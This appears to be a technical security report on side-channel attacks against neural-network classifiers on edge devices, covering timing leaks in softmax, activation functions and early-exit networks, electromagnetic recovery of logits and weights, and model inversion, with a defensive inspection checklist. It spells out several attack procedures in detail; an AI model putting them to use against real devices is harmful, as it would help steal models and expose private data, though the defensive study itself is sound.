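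If the compiled code skips a class by branching around the exponential, that class takes less time. Suppose the threshold in the ten-class example were −50. The highest score is 60, so softmax would skip the classes that score below 10, which are 2, 6 and 9. An attacker who had already seen the argmax pattern would then know that the runner-up was class 3.

These pages describe a rule, not a measured leak. How much the rule could reveal depends on the model. Two 8-bit logits can differ by at most 255 steps, so a threshold of −255 or lower never skips anything. The processor may also avoid the branch by calculating every exponential and then setting the unwanted ones to zero.

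Integer code may look up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them, so the address it reads depends on the score. This matters most on phones and other devices where an attacker's program can share a cache with the classifier.

Even a softmax without branches or tables has to load each logit from memory. Researchers have recovered logits from the electromagnetic emissions during this step in NNoM, an open-source library for microcontrollers.

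### Exponentials with several paths

Floating-point softmax normally calculates exponentials with a library function such as expf. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of expf Intel supplies for protected programs can finish in 11 ways, depending on its input. Above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and the function returns after only 17 instructions. Below about −103.97, the result is too small and it returns after 18. Ordinary inputs take longer, and the path changes again at about ±0.35 and ±1.04. Inputs extremely close to zero have their own path. The other optimised versions the researchers found use a similar algorithm.

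Because softmax subtracts the highest logit first, the input to expf is each class's distance below the winner. An attacker who can tell the paths apart would learn roughly how close each class came:

| Distance below the highest logit | Probability compared with the winner's |
|---|---|
| 0 | equal |
| up to 0.35 | more than 71% |
| 0.35 to 1.04 | 35% to 71% |
| more than 1.04 | less than 35% |

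For the doorbell's logits of 4, 2 and 1, the inputs to expf are 0, −2 and −3. An attacker who sees the paths taken can identify the winning class, but learns only that the other two logits were more than 1.04 below the top logit. If the logits were 4, 3.8 and 3.2, all three classes would take different paths. The leak is therefore most informative for close decisions, which an attacker looks for when mapping a decision boundary.

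Spielman and colleagues classified the softmax in TensorFlow Lite Micro as insecure because its memory accesses depend on the data, but they did not attack softmax in this way.

Counting instructions does not reveal every timing difference, because some x86 processors take longer to handle subnormal numbers, which are non-zero values too small for the normal floating-point format. Spielman and colleagues cite an attack by Gongye, Fei and Wahl that exploits these delays. In certain cases, an attacker with precise timings for each layer can use it to recover a complete model.

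### Activation functions with branches

An attacker can learn something about the final scores from the running time of the hidden layers, even though those layers run before the scores exist. Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, used this timing to create adversarial examples against microcontrollers that returned only labels. The attacker did not know the architecture or the weights.

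The attack relies on an ordinary way of writing ReLU, with a branch that copies the input to the output if it is positive and writes zero otherwise. On the Arm Cortex-M4 in the experiments, this branch made an active neuron take two cycles longer than an inactive one, so the network's running time increased with the number of active neurons. In simulations, activating more neurons generally lowered the probability of the correct class. The attacker could therefore use running time as a rough substitute for the missing confidence score.

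The attack adjusts an image one pixel at a time:

1. The attacker adds a small amount to one pixel and measures the running time.
2. They subtract the same amount from the original pixel and measure again.
3. They note which change took longer, then do the same for every other pixel.
4. They apply all the slower changes together and check the label. If it has not changed, they repeat the process with a larger amount.

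An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each round takes 1,568 queries, at two queries per pixel. Three rounds, with changes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, take 4,704 queries. For comparison, the paper cites label-only attacks that need 23,000 to 300,000 queries on MNIST.

Over 1,000 MNIST images, Nakai and colleagues had to change an image by an average of 0.16 to cause a mistake, compared with 0.35 for random noise. For a convolutional network that classified small colour photographs on a Cortex-M7, the averages were 0.26 and 0.44. Random noise is a weak baseline because it is chosen without any information about the model. The results show that timing helps, but not that it works as well as real scores.

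The researchers confirmed the cause by removing it. They padded the shorter path with two instructions that do nothing, so that both paths took the same time. In a test with one image of each digit, the average change needed rose from 0.135 to 0.38, which was larger than for random noise. The fix added 56 bytes of code and, for a typical input, about 2 microseconds, or 0.001% of the total running time.

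The leak was also small. Two cycles at 120 MHz last about 17 nanoseconds, so interruptions from other software could easily hide the effect of a few neurons. The test boards had a single core and predictable timing, so a phone would probably be a much harder target for this attack.

It did not work on Nvidia's Jetson Nano or Google's Coral Edge TPU, two devices with neural-network accelerators. The researchers think this is because both calculate many activations in parallel. They expect the leak to return in accelerators that save time by skipping inactive neurons.

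Sigmoid, another activation function, showed the opposite pattern, with active neurons tending to take less time. An attacker who does not know which function a model uses can try both patterns.

### From activation timing to weights

Some devices run their models in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep a program's data secret even from the operating system. Arm's version for phones is TrustZone. Intel's SGX runs the program in an encrypted region of memory called an enclave. Neither makes the code inside constant-time, and Intel leaves it to developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

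Spielman and colleagues ran TensorFlow Lite Micro in an SGX enclave and attacked it with full control of the operating system. They used SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave after every instruction. This showed them which 4-kilobyte page each instruction used, although they could not read the enclave's memory. The sequence of pages let them count the instructions in every call to expf and work out which path the call had taken.

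The first target used expf directly as the activation function. Suppose a neuron multiplies its only input by a secret weight and has no bias. The attacker raises the input until the product reaches 88.72168, where expf switches to its overflow path. If this happens at an input of 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 divided by 3.2164, or about 27.58. With more inputs and a bias, each switching point gives one linear equation, as a confidence score does in the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The points must come from at least two different thresholds to fix the scale of the weights.

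The target's first layer had 11 inputs and 100 neurons, so it had 1,200 weights and biases. After some initial queries to find a suitable range, about 20 search steps per parameter reduced the average error to less than 1%. Those steps amount to about 24,000 queries for the layer. After 55 steps, the average error was about 0.0004, but the largest was still about 0.15.

A second network used sigmoid. TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid code also has branches, returning 1 immediately if the input is above 16.62 and using a simpler formula if it is below −9. The researchers recovered the first layer of this network as well. In the second layer, they found many switching points but could not determine their signs, so they could not solve for the weights. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, which limits the values an attacker can send to later layers.

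When a classifier uses this sigmoid code for its final score, the same branches compare the logit with thresholds. In the earlier two-class model, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, if the second input is zero, the code changes path when the first input reaches 8.06 and again when it falls to −4.75. The logit changes by 25.62 between these points, which are 12.81 apart, so the first weight is 2. Either point then gives the bias, and a similar search gives the second weight.

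The experiment does not transfer directly to a typical microcontroller. SGX-Step gave the researchers noise-free counts, while an attacker with a probe would have to estimate each path's length from a trace. The attack also needs very large and finely adjustable inputs. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that normalising or quantising the inputs might block the fast search and leave only partial recovery. An 8-bit model that accepts only camera images is therefore much less exposed than the networks they tested.

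Their survey of common libraries is more widely useful. It recorded whether the memory accesses of each function depended on its input:

| Library | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, no optimisation | yes | yes | yes |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimised for size | no | yes | yes |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro with the standard Linux library, optimised for size | no | yes | yes |
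| TensorFlow Lite | no | no | no |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | no | no | no |
| PyTorch | no | yes | only without AVX |

AVX is a set of x86 instructions that handle several numbers at once, and code that uses them tends to branch less. A "no" in the table does not guarantee constant running time, because individual instructions may still take longer for some values.

The first two rows come from the same source code. When optimising for size, the compiler turned the comparison in ReLU into an instruction that selects one of two values, but without optimisation it produced a branch. A developer who checks only the source code, or only a debug build, may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the finished product.

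### Networks that stop early

A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's prediction and skips the remaining layers. The usual test is whether the highest probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Stopping early saves energy, but anyone who can see where the network stopped learns whether the confidence was above the threshold.

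*Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) studies sensors that run the first part of a network and send its intermediate results to a server only when the confidence of the early prediction is too low to stop there. The communication is encrypted, but an eavesdropper without physical access can still see whether the sensor sent anything.

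Whether a network stops early can reveal the predicted class because networks are more confident about some classes than others. In a speech-recognition example, average confidence was 0.833 for the word "on" and 0.762 for "off". The network stopped early for 61.61% of its "on" predictions and 33.44% of its "off" predictions. If the two words are equally common, an early exit makes "on" about 65% likely.

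Sensor readings close together in time often belong to the same class, so an attacker can combine several decisions. If ten predictions in a row are all the same word and six of them end early, the probability of "on" rises to about 81%, assuming the decisions are otherwise independent.

Across ten tasks, an attacker who knew the model inferred its most frequent prediction over a short period with over 1.85 times the accuracy of random guessing. An attacker without knowledge of the model was still 1.56 times as accurate as random guessing. In some cases the leak exposed more than 80% of the predictions. These attacks recover classes, not complete sets of scores. But an attacker who can also choose the inputs could search for an input on which the network only just stops early, and would then know that the highest probability for that input was almost equal to the threshold.

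Sending every input to the same exit closes the leak but gives up the benefit of the design. Kannan and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first gives each class its own threshold, so that inputs from every class exit early about equally often. It reduces the leak and keeps accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the original, but the researchers prove that it cannot guarantee privacy. The second also makes the choice of exit partly random. In their tests, it protected predictions as well as completely random exits did and was usually more accurate.

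When the whole network runs on one device, its running time reveals which exit it used. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified the exit from the response time with over 99% accuracy. The attacker in this study is a cloud provider that supplies a manipulated model to its customers. For example, an age-estimation model could send most photographs of white men to one exit. The provider could then learn about the people in the photographs from timing alone.

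Across ten properties, an average of 79% of the inputs that the attack flagged had the property, and the attack found an average of 71% of the inputs that had it. The model's accuracy on its main task fell by less than 1.3%, so a customer would be unlikely to notice. The researchers did not test edge devices, but a manufacturer that installs an outside supplier's multi-exit model faces a similar risk if an attacker can time the device.

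Exit information can also help attackers infer membership. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) found that multi-exit networks were less vulnerable to existing membership attacks than ordinary ones, but that the number and depth of the exits strongly affected the attacks' success. The paper proposes a defence, TimeGuard, against new attacks that exploit this dependence.

### Offsets that the user can set

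Some interfaces let the user add an offset to the score of each class before argmax. A doorbell might have a slider that makes it more sensitive to animals. Such a control reveals the differences between logits even if the device returns only a label. If the logits are 4 for "person" and 2 for "animal", the label changes when the offset for "animal" passes 2. An attacker can find that value by binary search, as precisely as the control allows.

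In exact arithmetic, offsets reveal nothing about the logits beyond these differences. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal the rest. The paper is about language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) much as a classifier chooses a class. Some services let customers add offsets, or biases, to particular tokens but return only the chosen token.

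The attack works because floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. In the 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32, from about 0.0000019 to 0.0000038. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and 4.0000014 to the second. Both sums round to 32, and the model's rule for ties decides the winner. If the original logits were 29.875 and 27.875, the sums would fall just below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to preserve the extra 0.0000014, and the second token would win. The two cases have identical probabilities without the offsets, but the attacker can tell them apart by the response to the offsets.

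With a series of such comparisons, Chen and Gong recover a pair of positive logits in at most 52 queries. The attacker must already know the approximate range of the logits, and the model must compute the same logits every time and always choose the highest-scoring token. In tests on a small language model with three common serving programs, a broader search recovered the logits for all 128 inputs on each program, using about 119 queries on average.

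Little of this applies to an ordinary classifier on an edge device, because most classifiers have no adjustable offsets and integer addition is exact unless it overflows. The rounding attack could work on an edge device that runs a language model, or on a floating-point classifier with a separate, finely adjustable offset for each class. In such a product, the differences between logits are the bigger concern, because they are easier to obtain and are enough to calculate all the probabilities.

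Chen and Gong's fix is to subtract the highest logit before adding the offsets. In their experiments, this removed every difference they had detected between sets of logits that differed only by a common shift, while subtracting it after adding the offsets removed none. The fix does not hide the differences between logits within a set, so a manufacturer has to restrict or remove the control to protect those.

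### A checklist for the inspection

1. Compile the code with the settings for the finished product and inspect the machine code. A comparison without a branch in the source may become a branch, and the reverse.
2. List every part of the application that reads a score, including alert thresholds and any code that sorts the classes.
3. Check whether argmax updates its maximum inside a branch. Then check the search for the highest logit at the start of softmax.
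4. Find out whether softmax skips low-scoring classes. If so, compare the threshold with the largest difference that the model's logits can have.
5. Identify the exponential function that the device actually uses. Look for early returns, separate paths for different inputs and tables whose addresses depend on a score.
6. Check each activation function in the same way. On an accelerator, find out whether the hardware skips zeros or inactive neurons.
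7. If the network can stop early, list everything that would reveal the exit, such as running time and radio traffic.
8. Check whether users or other programs can change the offset or threshold for a class, and how finely.
9. Run the code with scores that should take different paths, such as 1, 2, 4 and then 4, 2, 1 for argmax, and compare the cycle counts. Measure each function separately, because differences in one part of the program can cancel out differences in another.

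## What electromagnetic measurement has recovered: logits, neuron states and weights

A probe close to the chip can still pick up the scores from code that passes every check on this list. Coqueret and Sentieys used such a probe to recover all ten logits of a digit classifier from five traces. The same group later found that a probe can also show whether a hidden neuron is active, which gives an attacker another way to copy a model that returns only labels. Other researchers have read weights directly from the multiplications. The measurements so far cover small networks or parts of larger ones.

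### Ten logits from a microcontroller

Coqueret and Sentieys attacked an STM32F767 board with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor running at 216 MHz. The board classified MNIST digits with a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The network's inputs, weights and activations were 8-bit integers, and the NNoM library had converted the trained network into C code.

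The researchers targeted the first loop of NNoM's softmax function, which searches for the highest logit. For each class, the processor loads the logit into a register, extends it from 8 to 32 bits, loads the highest logit found so far and compares the two. The highest logit so far usually belongs to another class, so the processor loads some logits several times. In the ten-class example used earlier for argmax, class 3 has a score of 54, which remains the highest until class 8. The loop would load 54 once as the score of class 3 and five more times to compare it with classes 4 to 8.

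After this loop, NNoM ignores every logit that is more than 8 below the highest. In the example, only the logits for classes 3 and 8 would affect the probabilities. An attacker who reads the logits during the loop also gets those of the other eight classes.

### Why the profiling needed uniform logits

For this profiled attack, the researchers recorded 1.9 million traces with known logits, each with 31,000 readings. At ten traces per second, recording them would take a little over two days.

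A trained network tends to produce one high logit and keep the others low, so most profiling traces would show low values and the attacker would have too few examples of high ones to learn from. Coqueret and Sentieys solved this by changing the source code of softmax on the profiling device so that the logits it received were spread evenly over their range. With 256 possible values, this gave about 7,400 traces per value. The researchers strongly recommend this step but do not consider it essential.

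The signal was weak. The highest SNR in the trace ranged from 0.015 for some logits to 0.23 for the first. For each logit, the researchers kept only the readings with an SNR above a chosen threshold, which left 774 to 8,840 of the original 31,000.

They then compared three ways of learning the leakage from the same profiling data:

| Method | What it learns for each logit value | Result |
|---|---|---|
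| Templates | The average trace and how the readings vary together | About 66% average success after 11 traces |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of the readings | About 80% average success after 10 traces |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | A non-linear function of the readings | All ten logits within 5 traces |

An attack succeeds here if it finds the exact value, which a random guess would do once in 256 tries. The researchers ran each attack ten times. Exact recovery means that the traces contained more information than the Hamming weight of a single byte.

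Even with an average accuracy of 80%, an attacker may rarely recover all ten logits correctly. If each logit were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be correct only 11% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely between logits. Templates always recovered the fifth logit after eight traces but never the tenth. Logistic regression recovered every logit at least once but did badly on the fifth.

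Signal strength does not explain these failures, because the tenth logit had a peak SNR of 0.10, five times that of the fifth. But the researchers kept 6,299 readings for the tenth logit and only 774 for the fifth. A template has to describe how each pair of readings varies together, and 6,299 readings make almost 20 million pairs. About 7,400 traces per value may have been too few. An evaluator who had tried only templates could have wrongly concluded that the tenth logit was safe.

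### Using the logits to fool the classifier

Coqueret and Sentieys tested whether an attacker could use the recovered logits to create adversarial examples. They used ZOO, an existing attack that needs a model's scores but not its weights. ZOO alters an image slightly, measures how the scores change, and uses the estimated slopes to find a small alteration that makes the model score a wrong class above the right one. Coqueret and Sentieys obtained the scores by recording traces, recovering the logits and calculating the probabilities from them.

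The researchers allowed ZOO up to 10,000 iterations per image. At five traces for each set of logits, an image would need 50,000 traces in the worst case, which takes about 83 minutes at ten traces per second. This may be an underestimate, because they count one set of logits per iteration, while ZOO estimates a slope by comparing the scores at two points. Some images also needed more than 10,000 iterations.

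For comparison, the researchers trained a substitute model with the same architecture as the original, using a tenth of the MNIST training images and labels from the device. They created adversarial examples for the substitute, whose weights they knew, and tested them on the device.

| | Logits and ZOO | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the device | 100% | 56.61% |
| Average size of the change | 7.54 | 5.80 |
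| Requests | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100% figure excludes the images on which ZOO failed. ZOO works on the device's own scores, so every example it completes fools the device by definition. Its changes were also 30% larger than those made with the substitute. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 7.54 is equivalent to altering all 784 pixels by 0.27, which a person would notice. The researchers say the 8-bit inputs force both methods to make larger changes.

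The attack is easier than the number of requests makes it look, however, because the 1.9 million requests are for profiling, which the attacker does on their own board. The same profile should work on any classifier that uses NNoM on that type of board, but the attacker has to train a new substitute for each model.

Coqueret and Sentieys did not compare their attack with label-only methods. Some label-only attacks that Nakai and colleagues cite need fewer than 50,000 queries, so stolen logits may not help an attacker much if the device displays its prediction. They are more useful when the device displays nothing, because Coqueret and Sentieys's attack does not need the label.

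### How far the result applies to a product

The experiment was easier in several ways than an attack on a finished product would be. The researchers added a trigger signal to mark the start of softmax on the oscilloscope. They argue that an attacker could do without one because softmax is easy to recognise in a trace. That is plausible, but the attacker would have to find and align the right part of every trace, and any misalignment would weaken an already faint signal.

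They also compiled the code without optimisation, so the processor reloaded the highest logit from memory at every comparison. An optimising compiler would probably keep that value in a register and remove the repeated loads. Each logit would still be loaded at least once, so optimisation might make the attack harder but is unlikely to stop it.

The attacker also needs five traces of the same logits. These are easy to get if the attacker can send a stored image to the model, but if they have to hold a picture in front of a camera, noise and changes in the light will alter the input slightly each time. More classes would also make the attack harder, because the attacker would have more logits to recover and more chances to make a mistake. Coqueret and Sentieys did not measure how errors in the logits affect the adversarial examples.

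A profile built on one board may work less well on another, because two chips of the same model are not identical and nobody can place a probe in exactly the same position twice. Coqueret and Sentieys do not report how well a profile transfers between boards. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, also leaves this question open. It describes a template attack that recovered one 32-bit floating-point weight from the power consumption of a Cortex-M4. The team recorded 50,000 profiling traces with 500 random sets of weights, and built templates for the Hamming weight of the product of the weight and a known input. To avoid testing every 32-bit number, they started with rough values and refined them in steps. The attack found all 32 bits correctly 99% of the time with 171 traces, and every time with 263 or more.

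Fillo and colleagues profiled and attacked the same physical board, reprogramming it in between, so their trace counts are a best case for the attacker. A tester can use one board in the same way to get a cautious estimate of the leakage, but a real attacker may not do as well.

### Copying a model from stolen logits

Coqueret and Sentieys suggested that an attacker could also use the logits to copy the model, but they did not try it. Nobody appears to have published such an attack since.

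The query counts from Tramèr and colleagues suggest roughly how many traces this attack might need. At five traces per query, their attacks with scores would take 1,300 traces for a softmax regression model and about 27,000 for a small network. Those trace counts are a twentieth and a quarter, respectively, of the number of queries they needed with labels alone. The real saving would probably be smaller, because this attacker would have 8-bit scores instead of the precise ones they had.

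### Treating each neuron's state as a label

In their next study, a divide-and-conquer attack that first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2026, Coqueret and colleagues targeted the hidden layers instead of the scores. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can choose the inputs and sees only labels, but has no copy of the device for profiling.

A ReLU neuron behaves like a two-class classifier with the labels "active" and "inactive", so an attacker who could see its state could use the same boundary search as for logistic regression. The model's interface doesn't show a hidden neuron's state, but the chip's electromagnetic emissions may reveal it.

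The researchers measured this on the same type of Cortex-M7 board, with 32-bit floating-point numbers and code generated by X-CUBE-AI. The generated ReLU function ran in constant time, so timing it would have revealed nothing. But the function uses the sign of the neuron's sum to create a mask of either 32 ones or 32 zeros, which differ in Hamming weight as much as two 32-bit values can.

The attack recovers the network one layer at a time:

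1. The attacker records traces of ReLU for many random inputs. An algorithm called k-means sorts the traces into two groups by similarity. At this stage, the attacker doesn't need to know which group is the active one.
2. The attacker finds two inputs that put a neuron in different groups, then uses binary search to find a critical point between them. This takes about 40 readings of the neuron's state.
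3. After collecting at least as many critical points as the neuron has weights, the attacker solves for the weights and bias up to a common factor.
4. The attacker compares the neurons in the layer with one another, to make sure that each group means the same state for all of them. This leaves two possibilities for the signs of the whole layer, instead of two for each neuron. The wrong choice shows up in the next layer, where the equations no longer fit.
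5. The attacker calculates the layer's outputs and uses them as known inputs to the next layer.

Reading neuron states directly avoids much of the work in the label-only attacks described earlier. The attacker knows which neuron each critical point belongs to, so they don't need to sort millions of points into groups. The method also works when average pooling follows an activation function, because the attacker can calculate the averages from the layers already recovered.

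Neurons that rarely switch are still a problem. The researchers handle those that are almost never or almost always active much as Ito and colleagues do. They also describe another type, with one input that is almost always zero. These neurons can take up to ten times as many queries as ordinary ones.

The table shows results for four networks. The first two used 64-bit numbers and the other two used 32-bit numbers. All but the smallest classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

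| Network | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 2 neurons | 2,059 | 142,000 | 99.5% |
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 | 5,234 | 397,000 | 88.4% |

MobileNet is a family of compact convolutional networks for phones and similar devices. The shortened version has far fewer parameters than the two large networks but many more layers, and errors grow from layer to layer. The largest weight error rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer.

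As a baseline, the researchers trained a new MobileNet on the same queries and the resulting labels. Its fidelity was only 21.1%, but this comparison favours the side-channel attack because the queries were random noise, and an attacker training a copy would do better with photographs.

### The fidelity figures assume perfect readings

Coqueret and colleagues measured how well they could read neuron states on the board. To obtain these copies, they then simulated the rest of the attack rather than using real traces, and assumed that every reading was correct.

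The measurements covered 12 neurons and 10,000 traces. A single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. If the attacker repeats the input and takes a majority vote, the success rate rises above 99% with 7 traces and reaches 99.9% with 13. These are the rates expected if the errors in repeated traces are independent. If some inputs are consistently hard to read, repeating them will help less.

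Even 99.9% accuracy per reading may not be enough, because one wrong reading can spoil a binary search and each search uses about 40. Only 0.2% of the critical points would be correct at 85.9% accuracy, rising to 96.1% at 99.9%. But a first-layer neuron in the largest network has 3,072 weights and needs at least that many critical points, so about 120 would be wrong. The researchers suggest solving the equations with many different subsets of the points to find and discard the bad ones, but they have not tested this.

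Repeated measurements also make the attack longer. With 13 traces per query, copying the largest network would take about 870 million traces, or nearly three years at ten traces per second. The shortened MobileNet would take about 5 million, or six days. The evidence is therefore good that a probe can read a neuron's state through constant-time ReLU on this board, but much weaker that an attacker could copy a large network this way.

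The researchers also did not test an 8-bit network. They consider this the most important next step, because each layer's rounding would add to the errors that already build up with depth. In a separate attack, the group has recovered logits from an 8-bit network but has not copied that network. Its copying attack was simulated on floating-point networks, whose logits it has not recovered.

### The last layer still depends on the scores

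The method cannot recover the last layer because that layer has no ReLU and so no neuron states to read. Coqueret and colleagues instead trained a replacement on random inputs and the labels the device returned. When they combined the MobileNet's recovered hidden layers with the original last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%. Most of the copy's error thus came from the last layer, the only one for which they needed scores.

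An attacker who could read the logits would have a much easier task. Once the hidden layers are known, the last layer is a softmax regression with known inputs, the simplest case in the work of Tramèr and colleagues. The MobileNet's last layer has 64 inputs, so 65 suitable queries with exact scores would be enough. Coqueret and colleagues mention the 2023 attack as a way to get those scores but did not try it. That attack would require a copy of the device, which their attacker does not have, and the group has so far shown it only for 8-bit logits.

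Keeping this network's logits secret would lower the fidelity of an attacker's copy by about 11 percentage points. That reduction may matter if the attacker wants an exact copy, but secrecy offers little protection against adversarial examples. Between 97% and 99% of the examples made with the MobileNet copy also fooled the original, depending on the method used to create them.

### Reading the weights directly

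An attacker who can recover the weights from the multiplications needs neither scores nor neuron states. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were among the first to try this on neural networks, in *CSI NN* (2019). They applied the correlation method explained earlier to an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Cortex-M3. To get a cleaner signal, they opened the chip packages and placed the probe close to the silicon.

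On the 8-bit chip, about 1,000 traces were enough to identify a weight to two decimal places, assuming it lay between −5 and 5. An attack on a weight of 0.89 returned 0.890625. An error of this size hardly affects a classifier, whereas a cryptographic key that is slightly wrong is useless.

Batina and colleagues could also count the neurons from a trace, because each one produced a series of multiplications followed by an activation function. The activation functions had distinctive running times. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, while softmax took between 724 and 877, depending on the input. The attacker therefore need not know the architecture in advance.

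They report copies that were almost as accurate as the originals:

| Network on the Cortex-M3 | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers of 200 neurons, MNIST | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| 8-bit convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 78.11% |

For the convolutional network, which used Arm's CMSIS-NN library, the researchers needed about 50,000 traces to pick out a weight if the product was stored in a 32-bit variable, and about 10,000 if the code converted it to 8 bits first. The table gives accuracy, not fidelity, so it doesn't show how often the copies made the same mistakes as the originals.

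In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two edge devices with graphics processors, Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. A graphics processor runs many calculations at once, which makes the signal from any one of them hard to separate from the noise. The researchers removed the heatsinks and got usable signals from capacitors next to the chip, without opening its package. They assumed that the attacker knew the neural network's architecture and had an identical device, which they used to find when each weight leaked.

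They targeted EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks for image classification, with randomly chosen weights. They extracted weights from its first two convolutional layers using up to 20 million traces. On the Jetson Nano, recording the traces took ten days and aligning them took another day or two. On the Orin Nano, each step took one day. Analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take about ten years, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers.

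Using 8-bit numbers also made part of the task harder. The Orin Nano multiplies up to four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess several weights together. The attacker must be able to choose the inputs to keep the number of guesses manageable, whereas random known inputs were enough with the 16-bit floating-point numbers on the older device. When Horvath and colleagues reported the leak to Nvidia, the company acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access, which the seller of a consumer product cannot do.

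Researchers disagree about how well the approach works for complete networks. Batina and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the effort grows in proportion to the size of the network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, whose authors include Batina and Horvath, concludes that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly from shallow layers, and that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth.

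In the 2026 paper's simulations, the attacker sees the exact Hamming weight or distance, without noise. Copying an eight-layer convolutional network to its original accuracy took 5,000 traces, and copying an 11-layer one took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, which is in line with the 20 million that Horvath and colleagues needed on real hardware.

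The researchers give two reasons. The first is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs, so the values in deep layers vary less from one run to the next, and an attacker using correlation needs that variation to tell the right guess from the wrong ones. Real photographs produce more variation in deep layers than random noise does, so having suitable images helps the attacker. The second is that floating-point addition rounds its results, so when the processor adds a small product to a large sum, several different weights can give exactly the same result. Adding products of 8-bit values in a 32-bit integer involves no such rounding, so the weights of a quantised model on a microcontroller may be easier to recover than these simulations suggest.

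Recovering approximate weights took far fewer traces than recovering exact ones, and the approximate weights were often good enough for a working copy. A manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret therefore has to protect the multiplications as well as the scores, starting with the first layers, where the attacker knows the inputs and the published attacks have worked best.

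## What leaked scores reveal about inputs and training data

A manufacturer that can accept the theft of its model may still have to protect the people whose data the model was trained on or processes. An attacker can use confidence scores to reconstruct what a class looks like or to judge whether a particular record was in the training data. Some attacks don't use the scores and instead recover the input, or its category, from the chip's emissions.

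### Searching for the input with the highest score

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face-recognition models in which each class was a person. The attacker knew a person's name and wanted a picture of their face.

The attack treats this as a search for the image with the highest score for that name. It starts with all pixels at zero and works out how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. In symbols, each step is

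x ← x + 0.1 × ∇p(x)

where p(x) is the model's probability for the target person and ∇p(x) is its gradient. The search stops after 5,000 steps, or earlier if the score stops improving.

The researchers trained three models on photographs of 40 people, with seven training photographs of each. They showed the reconstructions to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to pick the person from five photographs or say that the person was not among them, so random guessing would be right about one time in six. For a softmax regression model, the majority of workers gave the right answer in 75% of cases, and in up to 87% of the cases where the person was among the five. Two networks with hidden layers produced fainter or blurrier faces, but the workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

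### What the search recovers

The result is an image that the model strongly associates with the class, which is usually not a copy of any training record. The gradient of a softmax regression model shows why:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ × (wᵢ − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₖwₖ))

Here wᵢ is the set of weights for class i, and the bracketed term is the difference between those weights and an average over all the classes. The search therefore produces an image of the features that distinguish one person from the other 39. Training blended that person's seven photographs into a single set of weights, so the search cannot separate them.

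The logistic regression example from earlier has weights 2 and −1. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the search always ends at (1, 0), where the score is 0.92, whether or not the training data contained such a record.

The privacy risk from model inversion depends on what each class represents. Inverting the doorbell's "person" class would produce a generic human figure at best, but if a door lock has a class for each resident, inverting one could produce something close to a portrait. An evaluator should therefore check whether any class represents one individual or a small group.

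Deeper networks were harder to invert. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) reports that earlier attempts on neural networks had not produced convincing results, even when the networks were simple. The paper's own attack uses a generative model, which has learned from public data what realistic images look like, and searches among such images for the reconstruction. This makes the reconstructions much more lifelike, but some of the detail in a reconstructed face may come from the public photographs rather than the victim.

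### Filling in a missing fact

Another kind of inversion starts from a real person's record with one value missing. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will develop a disease, and the attacker knows everything in the record, including the outcome, except whether the patient smokes. The attacker runs the model twice, once with "yes" and once with "no". The method in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) then depends on the predictions:

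| Predictions | The attacker's guess |
|---|---|
| Only one value gives the correct outcome | That value |
| Both values give the correct outcome | The value with the higher confidence |
| Neither value gives the correct outcome | The value with the lower confidence |

An attacker needs only labels for the first row, but needs scores for the other two. If the model predicts the correct outcome for both answers, with a confidence of 0.86 for "yes" and 0.71 for "no", a device that returns only labels gives the attacker no reason to prefer either answer. The paper also describes a label-only attack, which uses the records in the first row.

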